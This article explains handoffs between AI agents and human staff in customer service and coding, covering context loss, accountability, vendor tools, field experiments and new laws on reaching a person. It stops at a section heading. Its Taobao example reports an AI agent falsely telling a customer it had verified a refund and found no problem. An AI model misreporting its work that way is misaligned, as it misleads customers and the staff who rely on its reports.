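# Handoffs between AI and human agents: how context and accountability are lost and how to keep them

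## What a handoff is and what it has to carry

A handoff is when responsibility for unfinished work passes from one agent to another. Either agent may be a person or an AI system that can converse, use tools and carry out tasks with some independence. Doctors make handoffs at the end of a shift, and call centres make them when a caller needs another department. Customer support and other office work now often goes through several handoffs in a row, as when an AI agent opens a case, an employee takes it over, and another AI agent finishes it.

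Some of the most careful definitions of a handoff come from medicine. In *Tool: Handoff*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) defines it as a standardized way of transferring information together with authority and responsibility. The agency adds that confusion over who is responsible, or exactly when authority moves, has been a major contributor to medical error. Makers of support software use the word more narrowly. In Google Cloud's *CX Agent Studio handoff*, it means transferring a customer's conversation from Google's AI agent to a human agent. For Zendesk, which sells helpdesk software, it means making an employee the "first responder" in place of the AI agent. These definitions cover only conversations, so they leave out other work, such as a payment. They also count a case as handed over once the chat has been transferred, even if nobody has taken responsibility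 for the promises made in it.

The sender is the agent that gives up the work, and the receiver is the agent that takes it on. A chain is all the agents and handoffs that one case passes through, from first contact to final outcome. An escalation is a handoff to an agent with more ability or authority, most often from an AI agent to an employee. Many handoffs go in the other direction, such as when an employee approves a refund and leaves the payment to software.

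Responsibility passes at a particular moment, and someone has to be able to identify it. When a text chat is transferred, software from the communications company Twilio (2026) marks the conversation as handed off and cuts the connection that forwarded the customer's messages to the automated flow, so that the customer does not get two sets of replies. *HGC* (Majid, 2026), a proposal for organisations that swap one AI provider for another, requires that the outgoing agent lose the power to start new actions before its replacement can begin. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording work that people and AI agents share, treats the assignment of a task and its acceptance as separate events, so a case that has been assigned but not accepted is at least visible.

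### The refund case

The running example is an invented case. A customer writes to a shop about a broken coffee machine. An AI agent tells the customer that the shop will refund $400 once it has checked a photo of the fault. An employee takes over, waives the $30 fee for collecting the machine and promises a call by Friday. A back-office AI agent, which never deals with customers, then pays the refund based on the employee's note. When the customer writes again, a chatbot answers without access to any of this history.

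The work has moved from AI to human, from human to AI and from AI to AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists the same three directions for delegation and notes that the literature has mostly discussed people delegating to AI. Delegation resembles a handoff, but in the paper's account it includes continued monitoring of the work. In a handoff, the sender has often gone because the employee's shift is over or the AI agent's session has closed, so the receiver has nobody to ask. Work can also pass from human to human, as it would here if the employee went off duty on Thursday and left the Friday call to a colleague.

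The chatbot receives an unfinished case, even though the customer has started a new chat. The case stays unfinished until someone makes the promised call, and the chatbot is now the only agent in contact with the customer. The customer is still dealing with the same shop about the same coffee machine.

### Cold and warm transfers

Call centres transfer customers either cold, without briefing the person who takes over, or warm, with a briefing first. The Kentucky Health Benefit Exchange warns staff in its job aid *Transferring Interactions* (2023) that cold transfers make callers explain their need again, and it prefers warm transfers in almost all cases. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services, in *Transferring a Call* (2025), allows a cold transfer when callers know where their call should go or have reached the wrong desk by accident. There is little context to pass on in these calls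 because nothing has happened yet.

Organisations define a warm transfer differently. In Google Cloud's *Transfer calls*, the customer speaks with the new agent before the handover is finished. In Google Cloud's *Transfer a chat*, the sender leaves only after the receiver has joined. Kentucky's job aid asks the sender to introduce the caller or explain the caller's circumstances. In Wisconsin, according to *Consult* (2024), the customer waits on hold while the two members of staff talk.

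An AI agent could stay in a chat without telling the employee anything, or leave a thorough written account and be gone. Briefing is a better test of a warm transfer than the sender's presence, because the briefing is what helps the receiver. A handoff note is the short text that a receiver gets in place of the full case record or alongside it. It can make a transfer warm if the employee reads it before replying, but it doesn't provide a sender who can answer questions.

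### What the receiver may need

The briefing may have to cover six kinds of information, shown here with examples from the refund case:

- Facts of the case: the customer bought the coffee machine for $400, and it no longer heats.
- What has been tried: the AI agent has already talked the customer through a reset, which did not help.
- Unmet conditions, meaning things that must happen before an action is allowed: nobody may pay the refund until someone has checked the photo.
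- Commitments, meaning promises made to the customer, with their terms and deadlines: the shop will call by Friday and will not charge the $30.
- The limits of the agent's authority: the back-office agent may pay a refund but may not decide whether one is due.
- The customer's state of mind: the customer has now described the fault twice and is losing patience.

Published lists of what a handoff should carry tend to cover facts and history best. In *Agentic Metacognition*, Xu (2025) proposes that a failing AI agent pass on the conversation log, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and an account of why it stopped. A promise would appear in the log but wouldn't be marked as one, so an employee with customers waiting could easily miss it.

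The history also has to record what is uncertain. AHRQ wants a medical handoff to convey how uncertain a diagnosis is, along with the plan and its contingencies. Majid describes a similar problem in office work, where an AI agent sends an order, the connection fails before a reply arrives, and another agent takes over without knowing whether the order exists. Majid therefore distinguishes four states (not sent, succeeded, failed and unknown) and would block any similar order until someone has checked the purchasing system. If the shop's payment system stopped responding after the back-office agent had sent the $400, a note reading "payment failed" could lead the next agent to pay a second time.

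A short note usually doesn't have room for every part of an unmet condition. In the office tasks built for *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a study of handoffs between AI agents, the source record lists who can resolve the missing approval, which actions stay forbidden in the meantime and which fallback is acceptable. For the refund, that would mean stating who checks photos, that no money moves until that check is done, and that an agent may ask the customer for a clearer picture.

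A handoff has to carry the customer's state of mind because it changes what a good reply is. Shahid and colleagues give a sample record in which a reviewer rewrites an AI agent's draft about a damaged order, explaining that the tone was too procedural for a customer of eight years who had suffered repeated failures.

Each handoff in the refund case puts different items at risk. Because the AI agent put the promise and its condition into one sentence, the employee who takes over may receive one without the other. An employee who learns only that the shop has promised $400 may treat the refund as settled. If the employee knows only that a photo is due, they may offer a repair instead, and the customer will rightly say that the shop had offered something else. Information about the failed reset can also be lost, and then the customer repeats the reset.

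The back-office agent has only the employee's note to work from. Suppose it reads "Refund $400, collection fee waived." This accurately records the employee's decision but omits the photo, perhaps because the employee assumed that someone had already looked at it. If the note omits the waiver instead, the customer may receive $370. The Friday call is a harder problem because the agent does not make calls, so even a perfect note would not be enough. Unless the employee remains responsible for the call or assigns it to a colleague, nobody is responsible for it.

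When the customer writes again, the chatbot has none of the earlier context, so it may ask for a description of the fault, quote the standard $30 fee or open a second refund claim. With access to the payment records, it could confirm that the money had been sent, but it would still have no record of the promised call, which was lost one handoff earlier. If the customer gives up at this point, the containment rate rises because the contact never reached an employee, which is one way that figure can mislead.

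### Responsibility, authority, accountability and liability

People use "responsible" to mean four different things, which can rest with four different parties in a chain of handoffs. Responsibility here means the task of doing the work now. Authority is what an agent may decide or promise on behalf of the business. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and put it right, which can fall on someone who did none of the work. Liability is a duty to compensate or perform that a court can enforce.

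In a hospital, authority, responsibility and accountability mostly pass together. *Tool: Handoff* describes authority and responsibility as passing to the receiver, and *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* defines the physician's handoff as a transfer of both responsibility and accountability. That works because the incoming physician is a qualified person who can decide about the patient and answer for the decision. The shop's back-office agent takes over little more than the job of paying, and the note does not give it the employee's power to waive fees.

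People easily mistake access to a tool for authority to use it. Majid separates three things that a single "approved" flag would combine. A capability is an operation that the software can perform, such as creating an order. A grant is a standing permission, such as an employee's spending limit. A decision covers one exact action, so if a manager approves an order and the AI agent then changes the delivery address, the order needs a new approval. The back-office agent plainly has the capability to send $400, and it probably has a grant to pay refunds that employees have approved. But a working payment tool is no evidence of whether anyone approved this refund after the photo was checked.

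Accountability is harder to place. Tomašev and colleagues hold that delegation involves accountability because it assigns responsibility and authority. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, add that delegating a judgement to AI does not by itself determine who should answer for the consequences. They also say that an accountable person needs suitable understanding, access to the evidence, the authority to decide and a chance to respond. An employee who has to explain on Monday why nobody rang on Friday, but cannot see what happened to the note, lacks at least the evidence. These internal arrangements do not determine liability on their own, so the shop may owe the customer money even if every agent in the chain followed its instructions.

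### How current products pass a case to an employee

Support products mostly pass on the conversation and leave the business to pick out what matters in it. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, can send the employee the full history, all relevant variables and, if the designer adds one, a private message. The default fields include the topics the customer raised, the customer's phrases, the language and a conversation identifier. None is for commitments or unmet conditions, although a business can define its own variables. It has to name them carefully, because when topics have similarly named variables, the most recently defined one takes precedence. If a refund topic and a collection topic both stored a figure as "Amount", the employee might see the $30 but not the $400. For support systems without a ready-made connection, the business has to build an adapter, and what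 reaches the employee depends on that adapter.

Other vendors add a summary under certain conditions. According to Intercom's *AI Issue Summary vs. AI Conversation Summary*, a workflow can post an AI-written note after Fin, the company's AI agent, hands a conversation to an employee. The automatic note requires the Expert plan and a conversation of at least four messages, and Intercom posts no more than two per conversation in an hour. If a customer reported an electric shock in a first message and went straight through to an employee, the employee would therefore receive no note. If the employee uses another company's helpdesk, the note appears only if the connection copies internal notes. Twilio's transfer includes identifiers for the conversation, the stored memory and the customer's profile, plus any attributes that the business has defined. Employees also see a summary if an administrator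 has turned on that feature, which Twilio's *AI to human handoff* lists as beta. When a conversation is escalated, Zendesk adds its history to the employee's ticket, the record of one support request, according to Zendesk's *Understanding AI agent tickets for AI agent only conversations*.

A product's settings can affect what a handoff carries as much as the choice of product does. Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff* explains that Agentforce Voice, the company's AI agent for phone calls, by default transfers callers as soon as they ask for a human, with no chance to collect details first. A business can instead configure the agent to ask for an email address or open a case before transferring the call. Either way, the employee gets material to read, but Zhu and colleagues note that the documentation for Copilot Studio, Fin and Agentforce describes no test of whether the employee has understood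 it.

Zendesk calls the return from employee to AI agent a handback, and in effect it ends one conversation so that another can start. The AI agent becomes first responder again only when the ticket's status changes from Solved to Closed. This happens after four days by default, though a business can close tickets at once or wait up to 28 days. Suppose the employee in the refund case marks the ticket Solved on Monday but still has to call the customer. With the default setting, the ticket closes on Friday. If the customer writes on Saturday to ask why nobody called, the message starts a new conversation with the AI agent, in a process that Zendesk designed for new problems.

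## Deciding when to hand over, and giving the customer a way to ask

In the refund case, the shop's AI agent could pass the customer to an employee for any of five reasons. It may lack the ability to handle the request, for example if it cannot tell from the photo whether the heating element has failed. It may lack the authority, because it has all the information about the $30 collection fee but cannot waive it. Software that scores the customer's messages may detect frustration. An employee who supervises the chat may step in, or the customer may ask for a person.

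A limit of authority is the easiest to handle because the business knows in advance what the agent may not decide, and can have it hand over as soon as the subject comes up. A limit of ability is harder to recognise. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. A customer had paid 653 for a product and got only 598 back. The AI agent followed its standard procedure and wrongly replied that it had verified the refund and found no problem. Two messages later it asked about the order number. A human worker took over, found a service fee that the refund request had left out, and returned the rest of the money.

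Software can detect frustration only after the customer has become frustrated. A supervisor can act sooner, though only on the chats they are watching. Customers can also ask for a person themselves, which requires no detection, but they have to know that one is available and how to ask.

### Too early and too late

If the AI agent hands over too early, the customer queues for an answer that software could have given at once, and an employee spends time giving it. If it hands over too late, the customer has wasted time on failed attempts and is already annoyed when they reach an employee.

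Suppose that only the customer's time matters, that another attempt by the AI agent takes t minutes and succeeds with probability p, and that waiting for an employee and dealing with them takes W minutes. Trying again before handing over takes t + (1 − p)W minutes on average, because the customer still needs the employee if the attempt fails. Another attempt therefore saves time only if t is less than pW. For example, an attempt might take two minutes and work one time in five. If the employee route takes six minutes, pW is only 1.2, so the agent should hand over at once. If it takes 15 minutes, pW is 3, so the agent should try again first. The right moment to hand over thus depends on the length of the queue, and a fixed rule such as "hand over after three failures" will often be wrong.

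Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, build a fuller model from the business's side. An agent works through an ordered list of possible solutions, each with its own duration and chance of success. After each failure, the agent tries the next solution, makes a warm transfer or makes a cold one. The best choice depends on how far down the list the agent is, how many customers are trying to get in, and whether an expert is free. When they added a small waiting room, a simple rule of transferring customers once it was half full performed almost as well as the best possible policy.

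That rule makes sense for a human agent, because other customers have to wait while the agent persists with a hard case. A chatbot can talk to almost any number of customers at once, so its extra attempts delay only the customer it is talking to and cost the business almost nothing. A business that considers only its own costs will therefore tend to set its chatbot to hand over too late.

### The Alibaba experiment

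The most detailed evidence on timing comes from the field experiment that Alibaba ran on Taobao in August 2024. Wang and colleagues published the results in May 2026. The experiment covered 680,676 chats and 647 customer service workers, all remote freelancers. For the first two weeks of the month, no one had the AI agent. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers had it and the other 345 did not.

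The agent took on only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats. It worked out the issue from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions, and proposed a solution from the same procedures the workers used. A designated worker supervised each of its chats and remained responsible for completing it, while also handling other chats without AI. One algorithm monitored the chat for frustration and another for requests that had moved beyond the agent's abilities. Either could transfer the chat to the worker, who could also take over unprompted. Wang and colleagues do not treat a customer's request for a person as a separate trigger.

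Across all chats, average duration fell by 3.2%, with no significant change in ratings or in how often customers came back about the same problem within seven days. The overall result for ratings combines two opposite effects. In the standardised chats, duration fell by 16.8%, but ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. In all the other chats, workers who had the AI agent received ratings 0.091 points higher than colleagues who did not. Workers with the AI agent switched away from these chats less often, so customers with harder problems apparently got more of their attention.

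To find out where the ratings had dropped, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 supervised AI chats by whether a worker took over and what led to it. They compared each chat with a similar one that a worker without the AI agent had handled from start to finish.

| How the chat changed hands | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a technical limit | 44.1% (4,879) | +19.1% | no significant change | no significant change |
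| Algorithm detected frustration | 8.6% (954) | +40.8% | +6.0 percentage points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% (1,362) | +9.5% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| No handoff | 35.0% (3,874) | −64.6% | no significant change | −0.858 |

The larger duration figures need correcting because Wang and colleagues read coefficients from a model of the logarithm of duration directly as percentages, which is accurate only when the coefficients are small. After exact conversion, the chats with no handoff were about 48% shorter than their human counterparts, and the chats with detected frustration were about 50% longer.

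The technical escalations are encouraging for anyone designing a chain. Customers who started with software that could not help them and switched to a person halfway through rated the service about as highly as customers who dealt with a person throughout. The handoff took extra time, but there is no sign that it annoyed them.

Multiplying each group's share of chats by its loss in ratings roughly estimates how much it contributed to the overall loss. Chats with no handoff contributed 0.350 × 0.858 = 0.300. Adding the other groups, with technical escalations counted as zero, gives a total of about 0.445, close to the 0.412 from the randomised comparison. By this estimate, about two thirds of the loss came from chats with no handoff. Chats with detected frustration had the worst ratings but account for less than a fifth of the loss because there were so few of them.

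This doesn't mean a person should have taken over more of those chats. Repeat contact was no higher in them, so the agent probably solved these problems about as often as a person would have. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the way it communicated. If so, improving how the agent writes would be cheaper than handing over more of these chats, which are where the business saves its time. But some of these customers may have wanted a person and seen no way to get one, and a visible way to ask would have helped them. The published results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

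### Why late handoffs went badly

Workers did somewhat less when the frustration algorithm triggered the handoff than when they took over for technical reasons. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0, and were proactive, such as by explaining or following up unasked, in 44% of chats, compared with 58%. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, but showed about as much empathy, according to a language model's scores of the transcripts. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put less effort into customers they considered lost. The algorithm's handoffs came late in the chat, when the customer's mood had already worsened, whereas workers who stepped in on their own judgement did so much earlier.

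The explanation is plausible, but the differences in effort are modest and one of the measures is hard to interpret. Workers accounted for 43% of the exchanges in chats with detected frustration and 65% in technical escalations, but some of that gap arises because they joined the frustrated chats later. Pay cannot explain the difference, since Alibaba paid workers per chat for both kinds, although paying per chat gives them little reason to spend a long time on an angry customer.

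The comparison by type is also weaker evidence than the overall result, because Alibaba randomised the workers but could not randomise which chats went wrong. Wang and colleagues matched chats on twelve variables, including the subject, the worker's past performance, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message. Matching makes the chats alike at the start, but it cannot identify the human-handled chats in which the customer would also have lost patience halfway through. Every chat in the frustrated group went badly, while many of their matches went well, so part of the 0.928-point loss might have occurred even if a person had handled the chat from the beginning. Likewise, workers may have stepped in early where they could see an easy fix. The ratings add some uncertainty too, because only 17% of all chats were rated.

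Alibaba developed the AI agent in May 2024, and current agents are far more capable, so the 44.1% share of technical escalations is weak evidence of how often a new system would need help. The timing problem will probably last longer, because a detector that waits for clear signs of anger will still act late. A business could give supervisors fewer chats to watch, or make its detector more sensitive, though that would cause more unnecessary handoffs.

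Wang and colleagues also consider making supervision a separate job. Specialists might intervene sooner and more willingly. But they would spend their days with customers the software had already frustrated, and could become less familiar with ordinary cases. The business would probably also lose the improvement in the other chats, since that came from workers who did both jobs.

### Why customers avoid the chatbot in the first place

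Customers also decide whether to start with the AI agent at all, weighing a shorter wait against a lower chance of getting their request resolved. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people to recall a recent contact with customer service. Nearly four in five chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with between a quarter and a third of those who had dealt with a person. But the chatbots had resolved only 34% to 42% of requests, while people had resolved 79% to 87%.

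In an experiment on this choice, participants had to sit through the waits. One option, representing a live agent, had a queue and then always solved the problem. The other, representing a chatbot, had no queue but failed with a probability that participants knew in advance, and a failure sent them into a queue for a second stage. Participants earned a fixed reward at the end, so it made sense to pick whichever option was faster on average. They picked the chatbot considerably less often than they would have if they had followed that rule.

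Kagan and colleagues call this gatekeeper aversion, a reluctance to enter a service whose first stage may fail and pass the customer on to a second. They tested whether AI was the cause by removing every mention of bots and humans, and participants still avoided the two-stage option. By testing another version without the uncertainty in that option, they found that unpredictable waits and the transfers themselves both contributed to the avoidance. Dislike of algorithms had no detectable effect when the two options worked identically, but it made people more reluctant to use the two-stage service when the waits were long. The aversion to algorithms was slightly stronger when research assistants played the live agents over a real chat tool.

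A better chatbot removes only part of the problem, because customers also object to the prospect of starting again. Kagan and colleagues found that more participants chose the chatbot if they saw the average total time for each option. When waits were short, it also helped if the chatbot admitted that it could not handle a request instead of always suggesting something. The researchers recommend giving customers faster access to a person after the chatbot has failed them. In the refund case, the customer who has just spent ten minutes on a reset would not have to queue behind people who have just arrived. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the published version of the research, adds that a business that fails to anticipate this behaviour can make the wrong investment and staffing decisions and face higher costs.

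The participants knew the exact chance of failure, whereas real customers have to guess it from experience. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, and only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. In their latest contact with a company, 49% would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant. Gartner attributes this gap to past disappointments, but part of it may exist because some companies did not offer a chatbot. The 27% figure also reflects what people say they would do, and someone with a lost parcel and no other option may well try the chatbot again.

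In the same survey, 87% said that access to a human agent is essential when a company uses generative AI in customer service. Gartner advises companies to limit the chatbot to problems it reliably solves and to clearly show customers how to reach a person for everything else. Customers may then be more willing to start with the chatbot, because they can still switch to a person.

### When a fast employee looks like another bot

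A failed chatbot can also damage the customer's first impression of the employee who takes over. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 customer service agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Agents who received AI-written suggestions replied 22% faster, and their messages scored higher on empathy, information and solutions. But when an agent replied very quickly after a bot had failed, customers suspected that they were still talking to a bot. In those conversations, slower replies helped to rebuild trust and improved customers' sentiment.

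An employee could give their name and mention something specific from the earlier chat, such as the reset that did not work. This may reassure the customer more than a deliberate delay, which would add to the time the customer has already lost, but that is a guess. The employee would also need to have read the handoff note.

Speed and better wording also had little effect on repeat complaints. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, these complaints stemmed from operational faults, such as recurring delivery problems, which the agents could not fix by communicating well. Handing such a customer to a sympathetic person who has no power to act is unlikely to satisfy them for long.

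### European rules on reaching a person

Article 6(1)(c) of the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, in the version that has applied since May 2022, requires online sellers to give consumers a telephone number and an email address before the sale. Every means of communication that a seller provides must let consumers contact the seller quickly and communicate efficiently, but the provision does not mention humans.

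The Court of Justice interpreted an earlier wording in 2019, in case C-649/17, which a German consumer federation had brought against Amazon. The Court held that a seller did not always have to offer a telephone line and could use other means, such as online chat or a call-back system, if they allowed direct and efficient communication. The judgment did not settle whether a chat in which software writes all the replies would meet this standard. A consumer could argue that it does not if the software can answer instantly but cannot do anything about the problem, as with the chatbot in the refund case, which has no record of the promised call.

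The rules for financial services are more explicit. Under Directive (EU) 2023/2673, consumers who use a provider's online tools can request and obtain human intervention before they sign a distance contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states have had to apply the directive since 19 June 2026.

Spain's Law 10/2025, of 26 December 2025, is in force and applies beyond finance, covering large companies and providers of basic services. It forbids them to rely on automated answering as their only form of customer service and entitles customers to ask for a person. It also sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes on average. The law gives businesses until late December 2026 to adapt.

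### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule against what it calls "doom loops" in customer service. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the city would presume a business is breaking the rule if it has an automated system and no route to a person. It would be up to the business to rebut that presumption. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes the rule as a direct requirement to connect people quickly to a human when a chatbot cannot fulfil their requests.

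The expected route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in the queue for a person and tells them roughly how long they will wait. When no employee is free, or the queue is unreasonably long, the business may offer one of seven alternatives:

- the hours when people are available;
- a telephone number;
- a live chat;
- a contact form;
- a number for text messages;
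- an email address;
- a way to leave a message and request a callback, with a stated time for the answer.

The alternatives are far from equally useful. In Brinsa's account, only the callback comes with a stated time, and it would help most in the refund case, where the customer needs to know when somebody will ring. An email address would satisfy the same provision but leave the customer with one more unanswered message. But Brinsa also cites a public comment from a pharmacy customer who described yelling at an AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message, and who said a voicemail inbox would have been enough.

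The proposal applies to any system, AI or not, in which technology conducts all or "substantially all" of the communication. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* confirms that this includes phone menus. Businesses would have to disclose the automation at the start. Repeatedly and unreasonably sending customers to irrelevant menus, or giving them wrong or unresponsive answers, would count as a deceptive and unconscionable practice. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that the proposed penalties are $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. The rule would apply to every company doing business in the city, wherever it is based. The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November and plans a transition period once the rule takes effect.

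### California's 15 minutes

California's governor signed a law on the same subject three weeks before city officials called their proposal the first of its kind in the country. Under AB 1609, large businesses must try in good faith to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request, or book an appointment, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). They must also disclose when a customer service representative is a chatbot. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027 and describes the alternative as a callback. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes the news site Ars Technica, adds that the business may schedule the conversation within one business day.

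The bill's backers saw both a consumer problem and a threat to jobs. Its sponsor was District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026). Other unions warned that chatbots could displace workers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) says chatbots are increasingly common and that "everybody hates them". An earlier and more balanced analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), says they answer routine questions quickly, cheaply and at any hour, but do the most harm in urgent or sensitive matters such as disputed debts and healthcare.

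The time limit loosened as the bill advanced. In March 2026 it required a human within five minutes. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a submission from a free-market think tank, called this too rigid and argued that gaps in enforcement would undermine the bill's aims. By May the bill allowed 15 minutes on hold and an hour of waiting in total. A later California Legislature analysis describes a version that required only a good-faith effort within 15 minutes and excused businesses when unforeseen circumstances beyond their control prevented compliance. Only public prosecutors could sue under that version, for up to $10,000 per violation. The text that the legislature held in August, California Legislature's *AB 1609*, also exempted certain communications by hospitals and consumer reporting agencies.

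### What businesses object to

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) led the opposition to the bill on behalf of a coalition of businesses. In an April letter, it argued that artificial time limits would rush agents, cause errors and stress, and endanger data security. It also objected that online platforms would have to offer telephone support for any kind of problem, even for free services. In May, the coalition added that the bill would impose significant operational and compliance costs.

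The objection about cost is sound, because a business that must find a person within 15 minutes has to staff for its busiest hours or build a dependable appointment system. The objection about rushing is weaker, because the limit applies only to the wait before the conversation. Still, managers with a long queue may press employees to finish quickly, and the technical escalations at Alibaba suggest that good recoveries take longer than ordinary chats. A later version of the bill included an exception for some situations in which strict timing puts pressure on employees.

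In June, CalChamber asked the legislature to confirm that callbacks and appointments count toward the 15-minute requirement, and to clarify whether any live representative would satisfy it or only one qualified to resolve the issue. If any representative will do, the shop could meet the deadline with someone who takes a name and promises that a colleague will call. The customer would still need another handoff to get the $30 fee waived.

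## Choosing what to pass on: the full record, a summary or only the work done

If the shop finds an employee who can waive the $30, it still has to decide what to show that person. One option is the full record, with every message, action, result and failed attempt. When Salesforce's Agentforce escalates an email, for example, the employee continues in the same thread with the complete history, according to Zhu and colleagues. Another option is a handoff note, in free prose or in fixed fields. The sender can also pass on only the work done so far, such as a half-completed form or a payment in the shop's system, and leave the receiver to work out the rest.

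A full record takes time to read and includes the sender's mistakes, so a longer handoff isn't necessarily better. Three experiments from 2026 measured this trade-off with AI agents as both sender and receiver. Two used programming tasks, where automatic tests determine whether the work succeeded, and one used small puzzles with hidden rules.

### Taking over a half-finished repair

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an AI agent while it was repairing software and had a second agent finish the job. They call the effort the second agent spends rediscovering what the first already knew "handoff debt". They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports, each rated at between 15 minutes and four hours of work. They stopped the first agent, a Qwen model, at three points: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its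 first change following a failed test. Only 31 runs reached the third point, so there were 181 interruption points in total.

The receiver always got the original bug report and the files as the sender had left them. Depending on the run, it also got the sender's full log, a prose summary, a structured note with fixed fields, or nothing else. Software used the logs to fill in some of the note's fields, such as the changed files and the latest test command, and a model wrote the others. There were 2,172 runs in total, with three different models as receivers. In the table, a step is one action by the receiver or one result returned by a tool, and the figures are medians.

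| Passed on with the files | Qwen as receiver | Gemma as receiver | Devstral as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 steps, 46.4% solved | 49 steps, 42.5% solved | 175 steps, 34.3% solved |
| Full log | 41 steps, 52.5% solved | 21 steps, 49.2% solved | 73 steps, 49.2% solved |
| Prose summary | 53 steps, 51.4% solved | 33 steps, 44.2% solved | 123 steps, 43.6% solved |
| Structured note | 55 steps, 50.8% solved | 39 steps, 43.6% solved | 125 steps, 44.8% solved |

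Passing on any account of the earlier work cut the number of steps by 20% to 59%. KC and Budathoki found the saving again when they repeated 40 of the handoffs three times each. The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. All three receivers solved more tasks with the full log, but the two kinds of note produced a statistically significant gain only for Devstral.

Much of Devstral's gain came from leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the 181 handoff points, the sender had already fixed the bug, but a receiver given only the files had to find that out for itself. Devstral ended with a working fix in 77% of those cases when it had only the files and in 98.4% when it had a prose summary. That difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with the summary. In the refund case, the equivalent mistake would be refunding the customer a second time.

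The full log also helped receivers when the sender had learned something from a failure. When Devstral took over after a failed test and a further edit, it solved 19.4% of tasks with the files alone and 38.7% with the full log. The files showed the latest attempt, but not which test had failed or why the sender had made that edit.

With the full log, the receiver's first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of note. The log still cut the total text the receiver processed during the task by half or more, because the receiver explored less. The notes saved a similar amount, not counting the work of writing them.

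Neither the prose summary nor the structured note was reliably better. In one task, the log and the prose summary led to a solution, but the structured note did not because it left unclear whether the tests had passed. In another, only the structured note worked. It identified the bug, the relevant test and the remaining doubts about the sender's partial repair. Fixed fields help when the important information fits them, but information that doesn't fit can get left out.

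### Handing work to a stronger or a weaker model

Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, studied handoffs between a cheap model and a clearly more capable, expensive one from the same company. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each pair worked through all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with handoffs in both directions. The sender handed over at one of seven points in the first half of its typical run, adjusted for the difficulty of the task.

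The receiver always inherited the edited files. In addition it got the full record, a summary written by the sender, a summary that it wrote itself from the record, or nothing. Ganz and colleagues measured the results by quality recovery, the share of the stronger model's advantage that the handoff preserved:

quality recovery = (handoff − weaker model alone) / (stronger model alone − weaker model alone)

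Of the tasks that Haiku handed over to Opus, Haiku alone would have solved 60.7% and Opus alone 79.2%. Opus solved 69.2% when it took over with the full record. Recovery was therefore (69.2 − 60.7) / (79.2 − 60.7), or about 46%. The published figure is 47% because Ganz and colleagues calculated recovery at each of the seven switch points and averaged the results.

| Passed on with the files | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
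|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the sender | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the receiver | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Nothing | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A stronger receiver solved more tasks without the weaker sender's record than with the full record, by 3.1 percentage points in the Claude pair and 12.2 points in the GPT pair. A weaker receiver solved fewer tasks without the stronger sender's record, by 4.7 and 5.6 points. All four differences were statistically significant. It is less clear which model should write the summary, because the better author differed between the two pairs.

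Passing Haiku's full record to Opus also raised the average cost of a task to $1.61, compared with $0.72 for Opus alone, mainly because Opus had to process the long record at every step. Discarding Haiku's work at the switch point and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90, including the discarded work, and solved more tasks. The GPT pair saved money by handing over the full record ($0.36 against $0.47), but Sol then solved only 67.5% of tasks, when it could have solved 83.7% by itself.

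Removing the record eliminated only part of the penalty. Opus solved 72.4% of tasks when it inherited only Haiku's edited files, well short of 79.2%. The half-finished repairs probably misled it as well.

### Why the two experiments seem to conflict

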